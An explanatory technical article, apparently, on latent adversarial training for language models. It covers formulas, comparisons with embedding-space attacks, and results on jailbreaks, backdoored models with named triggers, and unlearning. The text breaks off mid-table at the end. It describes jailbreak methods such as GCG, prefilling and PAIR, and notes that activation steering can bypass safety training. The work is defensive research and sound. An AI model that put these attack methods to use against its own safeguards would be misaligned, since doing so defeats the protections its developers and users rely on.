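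This is the minimax formula of Mądry and colleagues, except that the perturbation is applied after $f$. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, so that the attack doesn't push the model into states unlike any it normally enters.

Researchers who use latent adversarial training don't expect a real attacker to have access to the hidden activations. They perturb the activations only during training, to make models more robust to jailbreaks, backdoors and other failures that developers didn't foresee. They reason that hidden layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than text does, so a small perturbation there may trigger a behaviour that would take a long search through possible inputs to find.

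The attack in this formula is untargeted. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted attack, with a harmful answer $\hat{y}_i$ as the target:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, \hat{y}_i\big).$$

Training then updates the weights to make the safe answer $y_i$ more likely under that perturbation. This version requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, so developers must know roughly what they want to remove, but not which inputs cause it.

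Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted training harmed the model's general abilities less and protected it about as well, or slightly worse, against most jailbreaks. It did much worse against GCG and prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Both attacks work by getting the model to start complying. A targeted adversary also does this during training, whereas an untargeted one may only make the model fail to refuse, which could explain the difference.

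### One training step

Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model against jailbreaks using triples of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, all written by open models. The request could be, for example, the earlier one for bomb instructions.

Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and settled on four spaced roughly evenly through the network. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own limit on the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation. The training program perturbs only the token positions of the request, because the attack and the weight update use different answers. The attack uses the bomb instructions and the weight update uses "I'm sorry", so a perturbation fitted to the words of the first would make no sense at the positions of the second.

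PGD then adjusts the perturbations at all four layers together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid f(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1-P(y \mid f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

The first part makes the harmful answer more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. (The formula shows one layer for simplicity.) When the attack ends, the program keeps the perturbations in place and updates the weights to minimise the same loss with the answers swapped:

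$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y \mid f(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1-P(\hat{y} \mid f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

The second part approaches zero as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, so it can't dominate training as the "away" loss did in early versions of CAT. If it used the probability of the entire answer, it would be almost zero from the start, because that probability is always tiny. It presumably applies to each token separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues write it for unlearning.

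As in CAT, the weight update also includes a utility loss on ordinary, unperturbed conversations. This can be the usual fine-tuning loss on answers from a dataset, or a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL penalty. They suggest that it may work better for a capable model when the dataset's answers are poor, because the model doesn't have to imitate them.

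Researchers use quite different settings for this procedure. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 attack steps within a budget of 6.0, followed by four weight updates, and repeats this 500 times. It perturbs the embeddings and three hidden layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which trains models not to leak information, uses 8 attack steps within a budget of 2.0, followed by two weight updates, and repeats this 60 times. It includes both the fine-tuning loss and the KL penalty.

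### Optimised perturbations and random noise

LAT might help simply by making a model more tolerant of noise, in which case optimising the perturbations would be unnecessary. Casper and colleagues checked this by training other copies of their models with random perturbations of the same size.

Some simple geometry suggests that optimisation should make a large difference. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla L$. The worst perturbation of length ε points along the gradient and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|$. A random one of the same length is nearly at right angles to the gradient when there are many dimensions, so the typical change is

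$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\|}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions at each position, so random noise there typically has 1/64 of the effect. Noise 64 times as large could make up the difference, but it would probably also drown out the information in the activations.

Casper and colleagues' clearest results come from images. They implanted eight backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Four responded to a small patch pasted onto the image and four to a natural feature of some images. They then fine-tuned the classifier on clean images using random noise in a hidden layer, adversarial changes to the pixels, or LAT. They tested robustness with the backdoor triggers and 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training.

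Each method must trade accuracy on ordinary images against robustness, so the researchers ran each one with various budgets and saved many versions of the classifier. They then identified the Pareto frontier, the set of versions that no other version matched or beat on both measures. Every version on the frontier came from LAT, for both the new attacks and the backdoors.

They also measured how much each method increased the area under its frontier. Compared with training on perturbed pixels, LAT's improvement was 68% greater for both the new attacks and patch backdoors, and 1.5% greater for natural-feature backdoors. These percentages compare improvements in area, not numbers of correctly classified images. Training on perturbed pixels was also a weak baseline for the new attacks, since it made most of the saved classifiers less robust.

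Random noise did relatively better on text. Casper and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise descriptions of people being injured. LAT beat random noise for classifiers that balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness, but not at every trade-off between the two.

### Removing backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five language models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored. Each model answered harmful requests helpfully when the prompt contained its secret trigger.

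The baseline treatment was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like CAPO, it is a form of preference optimisation, but it doesn't penalise overshooting the margin. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to prefer harmless answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with and without LAT. In the LAT version, the adversary perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer. The researchers also repeated both treatments with a competition team's guesses at the trigger.

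The table shows scores from a reward model on prompts containing the real trigger. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed trigger | DPO with LAT, guessed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
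| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

LAT improved the score for every trigger, and by more than the guessed triggers did. On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger. (The paper gives exactly the same DPO score, −4.343, for the last two triggers in the table, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

LAT didn't completely remove the backdoors. After LAT without guessed triggers, the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 0.0 with its trigger and 3.9 without it. LAT reduced general ability only slightly. In nine of ten comparisons, MMLU scores were at most one point lower with LAT than with DPO alone, and in the tenth they were 2.3 points lower.

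Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, which Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2024 by training a model to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training sometimes strengthened that backdoor. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test LAT on that model. They also knew roughly what their own backdoors did, and their training data contained the kind of harmful answers that the triggers elicited. If a backdoor made a model insert subtle mistakes into code, developers would have to suspect this before they could give the adversary a suitable target.

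Casper and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce nonsense sentences in response to words such as "alpha" and "bravo", then fine-tuned it on clean text. With some settings, untargeted LAT made these backdoors more entrenched, as did perturbing the embeddings or adding random noise.

### Making unlearning last longer

Targeted LAT suits unlearning because developers know what they want the model to forget. The adversary perturbs the hidden activations to help the model recall the unwanted text, and training updates the weights so that the model forgets the text despite the perturbations.

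Sheshadri and colleagues first tested unlearning with LAT on the Harry Potter books. They started with Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains a model on a version of the books with generic names and details, and added a loss that pushes the model away from the original text. GPT-4 then scored how much familiarity with the books the model's answers showed. The original Llama 2 scored 0.575 when the prompt included a summary of the series. After unlearning, it scored 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it, so most of the forgetting came from the basic method. Unlearning with LAT also worked better when the questions were in Spanish or used a jailbreak, but LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

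In a second experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two methods for unlearning potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security in Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, while RMU scrambles the model's hidden activations when it processes such text. They then tried to bring the knowledge back by retraining each model up to 20 times on the same two examples, and recorded its best score on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

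Without LAT, this retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT. Here are two of the comparisons.

| Subject and method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |
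| Computer security, RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 |
| Computer security, RMU with LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 |

In these two cases, the models with LAT regained at least as many points as the others. They closed a smaller percentage of the gap because they had forgotten more, which made the gap wider. They still ended up with lower scores, as they did in the other two comparisons, so the extra forgetting is useful. But these two cases don't show that LAT slows relearning, even though the percentages alone could give that impression.

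Two examples were enough to restore the biology score completely after gradient ascent without LAT. Someone with more than two examples could presumably recover more from the LAT models.

### Practical difficulties

LAT takes more trial and error than ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size strongly affected their results.

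There is no general rule for choosing which layer to perturb. On text, Casper and colleagues got their best results by perturbing early layers, such as layer 3 of 24 in the injury classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues spread their perturbations through the network for jailbreaks and backdoors. For RMU, they got the best results by perturbing the layer just before the one that RMU scrambles. Perturbing one layer earlier required a smaller budget, because with a larger one the adversary prevented the model from unlearning at all.

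The perturbation budget is equally hard to set, partly because some coordinates of the hidden activations vary far more than others. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the perturbation to each coordinate's normal variation, but this made no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of budgets in every experiment. The budgets of 6.0 and 2.0 in the two 2026 papers can't be compared directly, because the models' activations may differ in size.

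Training can also be unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle calculations that returned invalid numbers. They did not pursue combining LAT with R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, because training became too unstable.

All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* still used models with 7 to 9 billion. One of Sheshadri's co-authors, Ethan Perez, worked at Anthropic, but this isn't evidence that the company trains its own models this way.

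### Cheaper versions

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with perturbed embeddings to train models to resist jailbreaks. This took nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, but still ran in under 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU. In 2026, researchers tried to reduce the data and computation that LAT needs.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) replaces the harmful requests with 66 statements about personality traits. Earlier work on LAT used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. The adversary perturbs the hidden activations to make the model respond in ways that don't fit the desired traits, and training teaches the model to keep to those traits. In the closely related *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements. The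 idea is that a model with a stable good character will refuse harmful requests without having seen any in training. This requires a lot of generalisation, since agreeing with a statement about honesty is very different from refusing a cleverly worded request for a weapon.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation LAT requires. They estimate that an eight-step PGD attack accounts for about two thirds of it, so they run the attack on a smaller copy of the model and apply the resulting perturbation to the full one.

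To make the copy, they remove the quarter of feed-forward neurons with the lowest scores. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summing the absolute values over a sample of training data. Low-scoring neurons have little influence on the loss, so removing them should barely change the direction of the attack. In a test on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, this cut computation by about 20%, but GCG's success rate against the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised it to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%.

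The other saving comes from leaving the model's weights alone and training only a small correction to its hidden activations:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ selects a few directions in the hidden space. The correction replaces the component of $h$ in those directions with $Wh+b$ and leaves the rest unchanged. He and colleagues apply the correction to the last 20 tokens of the input. Correcting only the final token works badly because attention can still carry over the effects of perturbations at earlier positions. On Pythia, extending the correction from one token to 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

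The results below are for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where a successful attack changes the label.

| Model | GCG success, no defence | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, cheaper version | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |

On average, the lower-compute version used 29.6% less computation than full LAT and trained only 0.0118% as many parameters as the model has. It also reduced peak memory use by 57% to 74%, which may matter more to anyone with a single GPU. But on all three models, GCG succeeded at least twice as often against this version as against full LAT, and suffixes of random tokens succeeded 38% of the time on Qwen, compared with 6% after full LAT. It saved the least computation on the largest model, where developers would need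 the saving most. He and colleagues tested only classifiers and left models that write open-ended answers to future work.

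## How is latent adversarial training related to embedding-space attacks?

Embedding-space attacks and latent adversarial training (LAT) both search for vectors that make a model misbehave. LAT applied to the embeddings is embedding-space adversarial training, whose inner step is an embedding-space attack with a limited perturbation size. The connection is looser when LAT perturbs a higher layer, and depends on how much the layers between the embeddings and that layer stretch distances and on which token positions LAT perturbs.

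### LAT at the embedding layer

The LAT objective splits the model into $f$, the part up to the perturbed layer, and $g$, the part after it. Suppose that $f$ does nothing except look up embeddings, so that $f(x) = E(x)$. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(E(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

LAT applied at the embedding layer is untargeted embedding-space adversarial training. If a targeted attack replaces the inner maximization of the loss, the perturbation is the kind that CAT trains against. Casper and colleagues remark that word embeddings can be viewed as the "first latent state" of the network. In their text experiments, the method they call ordinary adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, so they are comparing the same procedure at two depths. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* lists the embedding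 as one of the layers that LAT perturbs.

CAT limits the perturbation of each token separately, while the formula above limits the whole perturbation, so the two budgets are not directly comparable. If each of 25 tokens may move by ε in the $\ell_2$ norm, the whole perturbation can have a length of up to 5ε.

Researchers don't agree on what to call these methods. Fu and Wang put the LAT papers under continuous adversarial training (CAT), which they describe as training in the embedding space. He and colleagues cite CAT as an example of LAT in their introduction, but later describe LAT as an extension of CAT to intermediate layers. Sheshadri and colleagues distinguish their method from CAT because CAT perturbs the model's embeddings "instead of its latents". Separate names are useful because the methods have different effects once $f$ includes some layers.

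The inner step of CAT comes directly from the attack papers. Xhonneux and colleagues cite the signed-gradient attack that Schwinn and colleagues published in 2023 and add a limit on its size. (Four people, including Schwinn and Xhonneux, are authors of both the CAT paper and *Soft Prompt Threats*.)

The appended vectors in the 2024 version of the attack look different but fit the same formula. Put some placeholder tokens after the request, and let $e_0$ be their embeddings. Appending a free block $e_{\text{adv}}$ is then the same as adding the perturbation

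$$\delta = (0,\; e_{\text{adv}} - e_0),$$

which is zero at the request's positions and can have any size at the placeholders. The attacks therefore differ only in the allowed set $S$. CAT allows small changes at every position of the request, whereas Schwinn and colleagues allow unlimited changes at a few positions after it. Neither set contains the other, so even a model that resists every perturbation CAT allows could fail against a single appended vector.

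### How robustness at one layer carries over to another

Now let $f$ include the layers up to some layer $\ell$. Write $e$ for the embeddings of a prompt and $\varphi$ for the function that turns embeddings into the hidden activations at that layer. Suppose that near this prompt the layers stretch distances by at most a factor $K$:

$$\|\varphi(e+\delta)-\varphi(e)\| \le K\,\|\delta\| \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

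Mathematicians call $K$ a Lipschitz constant. An attacker who changes the embeddings by δ changes the hidden activations by some vector η, whose length is at most $K\varepsilon$. The later layers receive only the changed activations, so they respond exactly as if someone had added η at layer $\ell$. It follows that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(\varphi(e+\delta)),\,y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\eta\|\le K\varepsilon} L\big(g(\varphi(e)+\eta),\,y\big).$$

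If the model behaves well under every perturbation of size up to $r$ at layer $\ell$, it also behaves well under every embedding perturbation of size up to $r/K$. This does not guarantee protection against attacks of unlimited size, such as those of Schwinn and colleagues.

Robustness to small embedding perturbations doesn't imply robustness to latent ones, because the ball of latent perturbations usually contains activations that no small change to the embeddings would produce. The implication from latent to embedding robustness assumes that the model resists every perturbation in the ball. LAT trains only against the perturbations that PGD finds, so a finished model may not meet this condition. The clipping that Casper and colleagues use also removes parts of the ball that an embedding attack might reach.

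### How large the stretching factor is

The argument is only useful if $K$ is reasonably small, but no single value of $K$ works for all inputs to a transformer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, a small change in the input can switch a position's attention from one vector to another, and the output changes more when those vectors are further apart. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds therefore require inputs of limited size.

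Most current language models normalise vectors before each attention layer, which keeps the inputs to attention bounded. But normalisation can also greatly enlarge small vectors, because it scales a vector's coordinates to a typical size of 1 before any learned rescaling. If an embedding's coordinates have a typical size of 0.02, normalisation makes them 50 times as large and enlarges most small changes to them by about the same factor.

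Longer prompts can also raise $K$. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a local bound for attention that grows with the square root of the number of tokens, $\sqrt{n}$. In measurements with BERT and GPT-2 on ordinary text, the constant grew more slowly, at about $n^{1/4}$, but the paper also constructs inputs for which it grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Going from 16 tokens to 256 would thus double the constant on ordinary text and could quadruple it on the constructed inputs.

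Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a guaranteed $K$ for several layers. If each of the first eight layers at most doubles distances, $K$ is at most 256. The real figure is probably much lower, because the direction one layer stretches most is unlikely to be the direction the next layer stretches most.

The product can become extremely large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes models trained with a limit on this bound. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary small model required a bound of $10^{264}$. A latent budget based on such a number would include every activation the model could have.

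A local estimate of $K$ around the training prompts would be more useful, and it could give developers a better basis than trial and error for choosing a latent budget. A developer could run PGD on the embeddings to search for the perturbation that moves the hidden activations furthest. This would give a lower bound on $K$ but not an upper bound, because PGD might miss a perturbation that moves them further.

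### A small example

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and that the first layer computes

$$h = (2a,\, 0).$$

The layer doubles the first coordinate and discards the second, so $K$ is 2. Suppose a request has the single embedding (1, 1), whose hidden activation is (2, 0). An embedding perturbation with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 can move the first coordinate, $a$, anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The hidden activation can therefore be anywhere on the line segment from (1.8, 0) to (2.2, 0), which extends 0.2 on either side of (2, 0).

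A latent ball of radius 0.2 covers this segment and also includes changes to the second coordinate, which no embedding can produce. A ball of radius 0.1 covers only the middle half of the segment. Two models that share this first layer illustrate how this affects training. Model A complies with the request when $h_1$ is above 2.15, and model B complies when $h_1 + 3h_2$ is above 2.4.

| Perturbation | Highest $h_1$ | Model A | Highest $h_1 + 3h_2$ | Model B |
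|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, up to 0.1 | 2.20 | complies | 2.20 | refuses |
| Hidden activation, up to 0.1 | 2.10 | refuses | 2.32 | refuses |
| Hidden activation, up to 0.2 | 2.20 | complies | 2.63 | complies |

On model A, LAT with a budget of 0.1 finds nothing to correct, although an embedding attack with the same budget succeeds, so comparing the two methods at equal budgets is not fair. On model B, LAT with a budget of 0.2 corrects a failure that no embedding could cause, and the correction might make the model less useful for no benefit.

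Discarding a coordinate can also help. The embeddings (1, 5) and (1, −5) are 10 units apart, but both produce the hidden activation (2, 0). Making the model safe around (2, 0) protects it on both inputs, while a small ball around either embedding wouldn't include the other. LAT's supporters hope for the same effect in real models, where a jailbreak or backdoor trigger may be far from the training prompts in embedding space but close to them at some hidden layer.

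### Perturbing only some positions

For latent robustness to imply embedding robustness, LAT must also perturb every position that an embedding attack can affect. In the models discussed here, each position attends to itself and earlier positions, so changing an embedding in the prompt alters the activations of both the prompt and the response. Targeted LAT, as Sheshadri and colleagues use it, perturbs only the prompt's positions. At the layer where the perturbation is applied, the response's activations are still unchanged, so the training doesn't reproduce the full effect of an embedding attack at that layer.

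In an extreme case, this makes LAT miss the attack completely. Let the prompt be a single number $p = 1$ and the first response token a number $r = 0$. One attention layer computes

$$h_p = p, \qquad h_r = r + 0.5\,p,$$

and the model continues with harmful text if $h_r$ is above 0.6. Normally $h_r$ is 0.5, so it doesn't. An attacker who raises $p$ by 0.4 increases $h_r$ to 0.7 and succeeds. But if LAT perturbs $h_p$ after this layer, and no later layer passes information between positions, $h_r$ never changes, whatever the budget. In a real model the later attention layers do carry the perturbation to the response, so the gap is usually only partial. It should matter less at early layers, where the response has had less opportunity to absorb information from the prompt.

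He and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of leakage between positions. They consider a defence that corrects the hidden activation at the last position, $T$, but leaves perturbations $\Delta_t$ at earlier positions. If $o_T$ is the normal output of the next attention layer at $T$ and $\hat{o}_T$ its output under attack, then

$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_{t<T} \alpha_{T,t}\, W_V \Delta_t\Big\| - \mathcal{E}_{\text{attn}} - \mathcal{E}_T.$$

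Here $\alpha_{T,t}$ is the share of attention that position $T$ normally gives to position $t$, and the matrix $W_V$ determines what attention copies from there. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{attn}}$ accounts for changes in the attention shares and $\mathcal{E}_T$ for any error left after the correction. Suppose that $T$ gives 30% of its attention to one perturbed token, the perturbation has length 1, and $W_V$ leaves it unchanged. The sum is then 0.3. If the two error terms add up to 0.1, the output at $T$ must move by at least 0.2. The theorem guarantees nothing if the error terms exceed the sum, or if perturbations at different positions cancel out.

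Perturbing the response as well would restore the implication that robustness at a higher layer means robustness to embedding perturbations, but targeted LAT can't easily do this because its attack and its weight update use different responses. It is easier to perturb the embeddings too, as Sheshadri and colleagues do in their jailbreak experiments. This trains the model against embedding perturbations directly.

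He and colleagues avoid the difficulty differently in their own classifiers. They perturb a window of tokens that runs to the end of the input, and the classifier writes no response, so no tokens follow the window. Since attention only carries information forwards, changing embeddings inside the window can't affect any position outside it. With a large enough budget, LAT on the window therefore covers all embedding perturbations of a given size there. It doesn't cover changes to earlier tokens, which would alter activations both before and inside the window.

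### Which hidden activations an input can produce

In the toy example with $h = (2a, 0)$, no embedding can produce a nonzero second coordinate because the layer multiplies $b$ by zero. Real layers may not have this limitation. Casper and colleagues say in a footnote that the mappings between layers typically can't produce every possible activation, so some hidden states don't correspond to any real input. They see this as the source of LAT's potential, since the adversary can explore states that developers' test inputs don't reach. But real inputs consist of tokens, and an attacker who can choose embeddings freely can reach a different set of hidden states.

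Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that freely chosen embeddings can produce any hidden activations in a transformer that normalises vectors before each attention and feed-forward part. Each part adds an update $u$ to the residual stream, so an input $x$ produces the activation $y$ if

$$x + u(\text{LN}(x)) = y, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad x = y - u(\text{LN}(x)).$$

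Normalisation limits the size of $\text{LN}(x)$, so the update can't be longer than some fixed length $M$. The right-hand side of the second equation therefore always lies within $\|y\| + M$ of zero. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required $x$. The same reasoning works for sequences of vectors and can be repeated for each layer down to the embeddings.

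The toy layer doesn't meet the conditions of this proof. It maps $(a, b)$ to $(a, b) + (a, -b)$, so the update $(a, -b)$ cancels $b$ however large $b$ is. If the update's length were at most 3, an embedding with $b = 10$ would still have a second coordinate of at least 7 after the update.

Latent and embedding perturbations still differ in practice. The embedding needed to produce a perturbed hidden activation may be very far from the original embedding, even if the perturbed activation is close to the original one. A small ball of embeddings probably produces something like a flattened ellipsoid at a hidden layer, extending far in some directions and only slightly in others. LAT's ball has the same radius in every direction, so it includes hidden states that the small embedding ball doesn't reach. The theorem also requires that the attacker can change the embedding at every position. An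 attacker who only appends a few vectors can't change the hidden activations of the request before them.

The theorem is a warning to anyone who uses embedding-space attacks to test what a model knows. Jiang and Haghtalab found input embeddings that made GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. GPT-2 can't have seen the article in training, so the information came from the input vectors. Their method reads the whole sentence from the output at once, while the attack of Schwinn and colleagues uses a few vectors to obtain an opening and has the model write the rest token by token. The vectors in that attack are less able to supply the answer, but the risk grows with the number of free vectors and the length of the target.

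Text can reach far fewer hidden states than free embeddings can. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{4699}$ prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. Because this number is finite, the resulting hidden states are isolated points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use this to study activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They prove that the probability of the steered activations matching those of any prompt is zero.

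The result also holds for steering vectors made the usual way, by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Someone could choose a vector that matches a prompt's activation at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next. In tests on three open-weight models, Mishra and colleagues failed to reproduce steered activations, both when they tried to recover prompts from those activations and when they used prompts containing many examples of the desired behaviour.

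Research on steering vectors concludes that controlling a model through its activations doesn't by itself show that a text prompt could do the same. The proofs concern steering vectors, but the counting argument suggests the same about the optimised perturbations in latent adversarial training. A successful latent attack during training is therefore not evidence that a matching jailbreak exists.

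A prompt that doesn't exactly reproduce the perturbed activations might still come close enough to cause the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues' theorems don't establish how close prompts can get, so LAT might help against text attacks even if no prompt ever produces the exact states it trains on.

### Different purposes

The methods use similar mathematics for different reasons. The table describes the versions designed for chat models.

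| | Embedding-space attack | Embedding-space adversarial training | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Input vectors, usually appended to the request | Embeddings of the request | Hidden activations at one or more layers |
| Budget | Usually none | A limit for each token | A limit for each perturbed layer |
| Target | The opening of an answer the model would withhold | A harmful answer | A harmful answer, or anything other than the desired one |
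| Who applies it | A user of the model, or a researcher testing it | The developer, during training | The developer, during training |
| Reason | To obtain withheld output, or find out what the model still knows | To make the model resist text jailbreaks | To fix jailbreaks, backdoors and incomplete unlearning |

Casper and colleagues state that the threat they consider is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space". They use latent perturbations only to train the model, so the training could serve its purpose even if the model still failed under large ones. Schwinn and colleagues, by contrast, assume an attacker who sets the input vectors, so a model that fails under such an attack has failed against the threat they consider.

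Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the same vectors as an embedding-space attack, but its use of perturbations is closer to that of latent adversarial training (LAT). Both kinds of training use perturbations in place of inputs that are impossible to find or would take too much computation to find.

The threat models also overlap for open-weight models. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can change its hidden activations as easily as its embeddings, and Mishra and colleagues note that people can use steering to bypass such a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues' assumption therefore reflects the problem they chose to work on and doesn't describe everyone who might use the model. The distinction between embedding and hidden-layer attacks matters more on a server that accepts embeddings, where a customer can set the input vectors but can't reach the hidden layers.

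Researchers could also test models with latent perturbations, as Schwinn and colleagues do with embeddings. Casper and colleagues propose this as future work, to find abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. A latent attack would have even more freedom than an embedding attack to create behaviour that no text could cause, so testers would need to check whether a result came from the model or the perturbation.

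## Is it better to perturb hidden layers than embeddings?

Few experiments have trained the same language model with both latent adversarial training (LAT) and embedding-space training. In those that have, LAT has done slightly better more often than not, but the result depends on the data, and the models are small and date from 2023 or earlier.

### A classifier and a chat model

Casper and colleagues compared the two methods on DeBERTa-v3-large, which they trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They implanted eight backdoors by adding 250 copies of each of eight mislabelled texts to the training data. They then fine-tuned copies of the classifier on clean data while perturbing either the embeddings or hidden layer 3 of 24. They tested these copies on ordinary texts, the eight backdoor texts, and texts people had written to fool a classifier. They scored each copy by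 the chance that it rates a random text describing an injury above a random one that doesn't.

As with their image classifiers, they ran each method with several budgets and compared the best trade-offs it reached. This largely avoids the problem that budgets aren't comparable across layers. LAT did better for classifiers that balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness, but not at every trade-off. Its improvement in the area under the frontier was 1.1% greater than embedding-space training's for the hostile texts and 1.0% greater for the backdoors. LAT's lead had mostly been far larger on images.

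A 1% lead could come from how the researchers chose the layer. They tried perturbing different layers and kept one that gave good results on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, whereas embedding-space training has no layer to choose. They also pooled LAT runs that measured perturbation size in two ways, so LAT may have had more chances to reach the frontier.

Their results on Llama-2-7B-Chat depended more clearly on the dataset. They first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, altering 25 of the desirable ones to plant each of eight backdoors. Then they trained it on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing either the embeddings or hidden layer 4 of 32, to see how well it would forget the undesirable text and the backdoors. They did this with two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails, a collection of answers people had labelled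 harmful or harmless.

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Forgetting backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | No clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | Embedding-space training better |

The backdoors were the same in both experiments, so the reversal must come from the rest of the training data or from chance. The tie in the first row probably means little, because the preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic's data seem so similar that a model can hardly forget one kind without the other.

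With either method, some settings strengthened these backdoors instead of removing them, and the result also depended on when training stopped. A developer who doesn't know the trigger word can't measure this effect, and so can't choose settings that avoid it.

These experiments on Llama 2 measured only how probable the model found certain texts. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks.

### Adding LAT to embedding-space training

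Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks, but they never trained a chat model against them with LAT alone. They gave one version of Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal training with perturbed embeddings, and gave another the same training with additional perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Comparing the two models shows whether LAT adds anything to embedding-space training, but not which method works better by itself.

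The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with standard errors over three training runs. AutoPrompt is an older method that uses gradients to search for tokens, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. The StrongReject judge scored the first three columns of results, and the HarmBench judge scored the last.

| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Embedding-space training | Embedding-space training, HarmBench judge |
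|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 6.5 ± 0.3 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 17.7 ± 0.8 |
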